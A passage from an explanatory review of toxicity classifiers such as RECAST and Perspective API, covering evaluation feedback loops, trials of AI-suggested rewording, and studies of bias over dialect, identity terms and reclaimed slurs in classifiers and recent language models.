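This is the opposite of the error in RECAST's experiment, where the model gave low scores to text that people found toxic. It arises because false alarms make up a larger share of all alarms as toxic text becomes rarer. For example, a hypothetical classifier might catch 80% of toxic texts and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones. Among 1,000 texts, 100 of them toxic, it would flag 80 correctly and 18 wrongly. If detoxification left only five toxic texts among the 1,000, it would flag four correctly and about 20 wrongly. Trying to eliminate the remaining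 high scores would then remove mostly harmless text.

Welbl and colleagues also used a separate BERT classifier to discard toxic outputs, so that Perspective API would not both select the outputs and score them. RECAST's experiment lacked this precaution.

Hartmann and colleagues argue that the field often neglected this separation. They reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API, and classified all but 18 critiques by how they used it:

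| Use of Perspective API | Papers |
|---|---|
| A system to compare others with | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training text for language models | 29 |

They worry mainly about researchers labeling training data with Perspective's scores, training models on those labels and then evaluating the models with Perspective again. A model that copies Perspective's mistakes scores well because the evaluation contains the same mistakes. They too cite Strathern, and conclude that Perspective stopped working as a measure once it became the standard.

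They acknowledge that their evidence for the loop is qualitative and that its size still needs measuring. Human ratings can help avoid the loop. Welbl and colleagues used them to find both real progress and false alarms, which automatic scores could not have told apart.

### Trials of suggested rewording in conversation

Suggesting other wordings may still be useful despite RECAST's result. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, tested suggestions in live conversations and measured how the person on the other side felt. In October 2022, they paired 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun laws. In some pairs, chosen at random, one person received suggestions from the language model GPT-3 before sending certain messages. One suggestion restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one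 made the message more polite. The writer could accept a suggestion, edit it or send the original message. Writers accepted a suggestion about two thirds of the time.

Partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation 4 percentage points higher on feeling understood and respected. They also scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect political opponents in general, and about 6 points higher when the writer had received all four planned rounds of suggestions. The writers did not report better conversations, but they also became more willing to respect opponents. The suggestions had no detectable effect on anyone's views about gun policy.

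Several differences from RECAST could explain the better outcome. GPT-3 rephrased whole messages, using techniques that earlier research had linked to feeling understood, and nobody was trying to lower a score. The messages were ordinary political arguments rather than comments that a filter had flagged. Argyle and colleagues did not measure toxicity, so their trial shows that AI rewording can improve a conversation for the person receiving the messages, but not that it can repair abusive comments. They found no lasting effect when they followed up with participants nearly three months later.

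A more recent field experiment was less encouraging, although it used conversation instead of rewording. In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) worked with seven large Reddit communities and recruited 893 users whose comments moderators had removed as toxic. Some chatted with an AI system that encouraged them to reflect on their behavior, and the rest were a control group. About a fifth of the conversations the team analyzed included some self-reflection, and some users expressed remorse. But the chats made no significant difference to how toxic the users' behavior was over the following month. Users with a more hostile history were also less likely to have a constructive conversation, which suggests that the chats went best with people who were already unlikely to offend again.

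## Evidence of bias over dialect, gender and other identity terms

A classifier that is highly sensitive to certain words can treat some groups of people worse than others. It may give a comment a higher toxicity score because the comment names a group, with a word such as "gay" or "Muslim", or because it is written in a group's dialect. It may also classify a reclaimed slur as an attack when members of the group use it themselves. These faults have different causes, so fixing one may not help with the others.

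Wright and colleagues published one example involving dialect and one involving gender. They ran no controlled test of either, so most of the evidence comes from other research.

### The examples found with RECAST

In the 2020 abstract, RECAST gave a score of 92 to "I saw his ass yesterday", a sentence in African American English that Wright and colleagues describe as non-toxic. In that dialect, "his ass" can simply mean "him".

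Sap, Card and colleagues had already tested the same sentence on Perspective API in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019). The sentence scored 95%, while "I saw him yesterday" scored 6%. RECAST's abstract cites their paper, so RECAST probably reproduced a known error on another classifier. The result is still a small sign that RECAST's model behaves like Perspective API.

The gender example appears only in the January 2020 preprint, where a sentence scored lower when "woman" became "man". Researchers call this a counterfactual test because it shows what the model would have done if one detail had been different. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues (2019) give a similar example in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, where toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as harmless. Such a swap isolates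 the effect of one word in one sentence, so the two RECAST examples cannot show how often the model makes these errors.

The 2021 paper adds only the participants' remarks about slang. Wright and colleagues conclude from these remarks that dialect and slang sometimes influence which words count as toxic, but they did not compare matched sentences in different dialects.

### Why naming a group can raise the score

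In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw found that early classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". They traced the problem to the training data, where the word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments.

Those percentages allow an estimate of how often a comment containing the word was toxic. In the team's test sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same was true of the training data, Bayes' rule gives

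P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

The last column below applies this calculation to other terms.

| Term | Share of toxic comments containing it | Share of all comments containing it | Estimated share of its comments that are toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
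| black | 0.7% | 0.6% | 11% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% | 6% |

A model trained on these comments therefore learns to treat "gay" as a sign of toxicity, much like an expletive. Dixon and colleagues attribute this to a shortage of harmless examples. By the same estimate, only about 270 of their 127,820 training comments used "gay" harmlessly.

To measure the bias, the team inserted identity terms from a list of 51 into fixed sentences, half of them toxic and half harmless. "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" is one of the harmless ones. This produced 77,000 test sentences. The team then compared the false positive rate for each term t (FPRₜ) with the rate for the whole set (FPR) and added up the differences:

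gap = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

As a remedy, they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data. The passages contained the most affected terms, and they added enough for each term's balance of toxic and harmless text to match that of the data as a whole. They also matched the passages by length, because short comments were more often toxic and the model was sensitive to length. They trained a control model with the same number of random passages added instead.

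The gap fell from 74.13 to 52.94, a reduction of 29%, while the control model's gap was 77.72. The model ranked ordinary comments almost as well as before (ROC-AUC of 0.959, compared with 0.960). A total over 51 terms cannot exceed 51, so the printed gaps apparently add up the ten training runs of each model. If so, the false positive rate for a typical term differed from the overall rate by about 15 percentage points before the remedy and still by about 10 points after it.

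RECAST's classifier was also trained on Wikipedia comments, and Wright and colleagues don't describe any such rebalancing. It therefore probably penalizes some identity terms, but it would take a test like Dixon's to show which ones and by how much.

Even that test would have limits. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) warns that artificial sentences may give inaccurate results for real conversations, where people discuss identity in many more ways. The researchers assembled 1.8 million real comments with toxicity labels and had people mark which groups were mentioned in 450,000 of them.

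### Dialect and the people who label the data

Adding training examples helps when the labels are correct but the mix of examples is skewed. For dialect, however, Sap and colleagues found that the labels themselves may be wrong.

Sap and colleagues studied two widely used collections of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, both labeled by crowdworkers. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model built from geolocated tweets and census data. Tweets more likely to be in African American English were more likely to be labeled "offensive" in the smaller collection (a correlation of 0.42) and "abusive" in the larger one (0.35). They then trained a classifier on each collection and compared its errors on the two dialects.

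| Error | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Non-offensive tweets classified as offensive (smaller collection) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Non-abusive tweets classified as abusive (larger collection) | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Toxic tweets classified as harmless (smaller collection) | 1.1% | 7.9% |

The classifier trained on the smaller collection was thus harsher on African American English and more lenient towards white-aligned English. It also gave an offensive rating to tweets by people who had identified themselves as African American 1.5 times as often as to tweets by white people, so the result does not depend entirely on the estimates of dialect.

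Sap and colleagues assume that tweets in African American English are, on average, as toxic as those in the other dialect, and acknowledge that checking this would require a deep understanding of social norms. The 46.3% figure does not depend on this assumption, because it covers only tweets that the crowdworkers had not labeled offensive.

To test the labels, the team asked new crowdworkers to judge 1,351 tweets. Workers given no further information judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of cases. The figure fell to 33.1% among workers told the tweet's dialect and 30.1% among those told the author's likely race. Both of these groups were also told that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, so part of the fall may be due to workers following the instructions. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that many original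 labels came from people who misunderstood the dialect, a mistake that labeling more tweets in the same way would repeat.

No single word accounts for most of the pattern. When Sap and colleagues removed the tweets containing any one word, nearly all the correlations remained. The exception was in the larger collection, where the correlation between the label "hateful" and African American English fell from 0.14 to 0.05 after they removed tweets containing the forms of the n-word that many Black speakers have reclaimed. Much of the apparent dialect bias in that label may be a failure to recognize reclaimed slurs.

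Perspective API's scores also rose with the likelihood of African American English, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.45 in the two collections, but the correlation was only 0.06 in a random sample of tweets. The labeled collections contain far more offensive language than everyday Twitter, so results from them may overstate how often the bias affects an ordinary user. Hartmann and colleagues add that outsiders cannot determine why Perspective API over-flags the dialect, because Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were or how they worked.

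### Group names in newer language models

Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, repeated Dixon's approach on four recent language models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. They used HateCheck, a set of short test sentences released in 2021 to expose specific weaknesses in hate speech classifiers. It includes 421 templates that exist in identical form for women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. People had classified 325 of these templates as hateful and 96 as not hateful.

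For each group, Wang and Song computed the excess error, which compares the model's errors on that group with its errors on the other six in the same sentences:

Δ(g) = average over templates of [e(g) − (sum of e for the other six groups) / 6]

Here e is 1 if the model gets the sentence wrong and 0 if right. Suppose a model recognizes "I really can't stand [group] like you" as hateful for every group except women. On this template, the excess error is 1 − 0 = 1 for women and 0 − 1/6 ≈ −0.17 for each other group. If the model misses the sentence for all seven groups, every excess is 1 − 1 = 0. The average excess over many templates therefore measures the effect of the group's name, separately from the difficulty of the sentences.

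The differences largely disappeared on harmless sentences. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group, but 8 of its 13 errors on Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes only for some groups. When every group had identical templates, the excess for Black people was 3.6 percentage points (95% interval 0.2 to 7.8), based on at most five flagged sentences. With only 96 harmless templates, the test could also have missed small differences.

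The results were different for hateful sentences. Hy4's miss rate was 8.3 percentage points higher for women than for the other groups, and DeepSeek's was 4.4 points higher. GLM had a smaller gap of 1.6 points, and MiniMax had no clear gap. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on hateful and harmless sentences) above 95%, so an overall score would not have shown these gaps.

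The models' written reasons suggest what went wrong. Hy4 called "I really can't stand women like you" a "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender", but treated the same sentence about trans people as hatred of a group. Wang and Song found this contrast in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 failed to flag the version about women but flagged others. A model's stated reason may not be what caused its decision, but the inconsistency is clear either way.

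Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, reduced the gaps only to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek. Neither change was statistically significant. The definition, which does not mention immigration status, increased Hy4's gap for immigrants from 2.9 points to 6.7.

All four models come from Chinese companies, and Wang and Song tested them on short artificial English sentences. The findings may not hold for other models or for real posts.

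### Reclaimed slurs

HateCheck's reclaimed slurs caused most of GLM's errors on harmless statements about Black people, but the identical templates contain no such slurs. Chance and Chang tested reclaimed slurs directly with 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, a slur for gay men (the "f-word") and one for women (the "b-word"). At least five members of the relevant community had judged whether the slur in each post was reclaimed or derogatory, and they had to assume that the writer also belonged to the community.

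Chance and Chang compared the majority view with the output of eight language models, four of them built for moderation, and of Perspective API. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

Here p is the observed share of matching judgments and c is the share expected by chance. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the three slurs combined, the systems' κ ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. All the systems did worst on language reclaimed within Black communities. For the n-word, nearly every κ was negative, and the highest was 0.04.

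Simple accuracy shows the same pattern. A program that always answered "reclaimed" would be right about 59% of the time, because that was the share of reclaimed posts. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's Omni-Moderation beat that, and only with a prompt that defined both uses. WildGuard, a moderation model from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post. Its developers designed it to detect harmful requests to chatbots, so ordinary posts differed from the inputs it was built for.

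The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models in the basic condition. The human judges were told to assume that the writer belonged to the community, but the basic prompt did not include this instruction. The longer prompt did, and it helped some models but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse.

Chance and Chang added a statement to the policy of Google's ShieldGemma that reclaimed language is not a violation. The model's F1 score for recognizing reclaimed use rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but this improvement was misleading. For the n-word, the model's estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.15 on reclaimed posts and by 0.13 on derogatory ones. The model had become more lenient in general, which raised its score because most of the posts were reclaimed.

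The two 2026 studies are consistent if group names and reclaimed slurs pose different problems. A model can learn that "Black people" is neutral in almost any sentence, but a reclaimed slur has no single correct reading because the same words may be friendly from one person and hostile from another. The studies used different models, and most of Chance and Chang's date from 2024, so newer systems may do better on the same posts, though GLM's errors suggest that the problem remains. Neither study tested dialect more broadly.

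### What a word swap can reveal

RECAST's live score makes it easy to run a counterfactual test, which gives users a specific, repeatable example they can include in a complaint to a platform.

A user can't reliably estimate how common this bias is from a few swaps. Hy4's verdict depended on the group named in 10.5% of the hateful templates. A user who tried all seven groups in ten of those templates, chosen at random, would have a 0.895¹⁰ ≈ 33% chance of finding no difference. Another user might find one on the first try and conclude that the model is almost always biased.

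A single swap can also mislead about the direction of a bias. In RECAST's gender example, "woman" produced a higher score than "man", which might suggest that the model flags text about women too readily. Yet Wang and Song report that the original HateCheck study found BERT classifiers missed abuse of women about twice as often as abuse of other groups. The findings are compatible because RECAST's example compares women with men in a single sentence, while HateCheck compares women with groups such as Muslims and immigrants across many sentences.

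Swapping words also cannot change who is speaking. RECAST takes only the text as input, so a reclaimed slur gets the same score whether the writer belongs to the group or despises it. Wright and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that people may use hateful words about themselves, but their tool cannot take this into account.

Rewording is also a poor remedy when the classifier is at fault. The writer of "I saw his ass yesterday" can lower the score by giving up the dialect, but a man who writes "I am a gay man" cannot replace "gay" without changing what he says about himself. Wright and colleagues argue that RECAST lets people both get around a biased model and document its errors. For people like these two, documenting the errors is more valuable, because getting around the model means hiding what it wrongly penalizes.

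In *Recourse for Reclamation*, Chien, Kay and colleagues (2024) propose a form of recourse that does not require rewording. Their system lets chatbot users adjust the toxicity score above which a filter blocks the chatbot's replies. In a pilot study with 30 people, it appeared more usable than a fixed threshold. This suits people who want to read reclaimed language that a standard filter would hide, but it would help the writer of a public comment only if the platform or its readers changed their settings.

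Changing the threshold also cannot correct scores that are in the wrong order. RECAST gave a score of 92 to "I saw his ass yesterday" and 2 to a participant's polite wish that someone would not wake up, so any threshold that allows the first sentence also allows the second.
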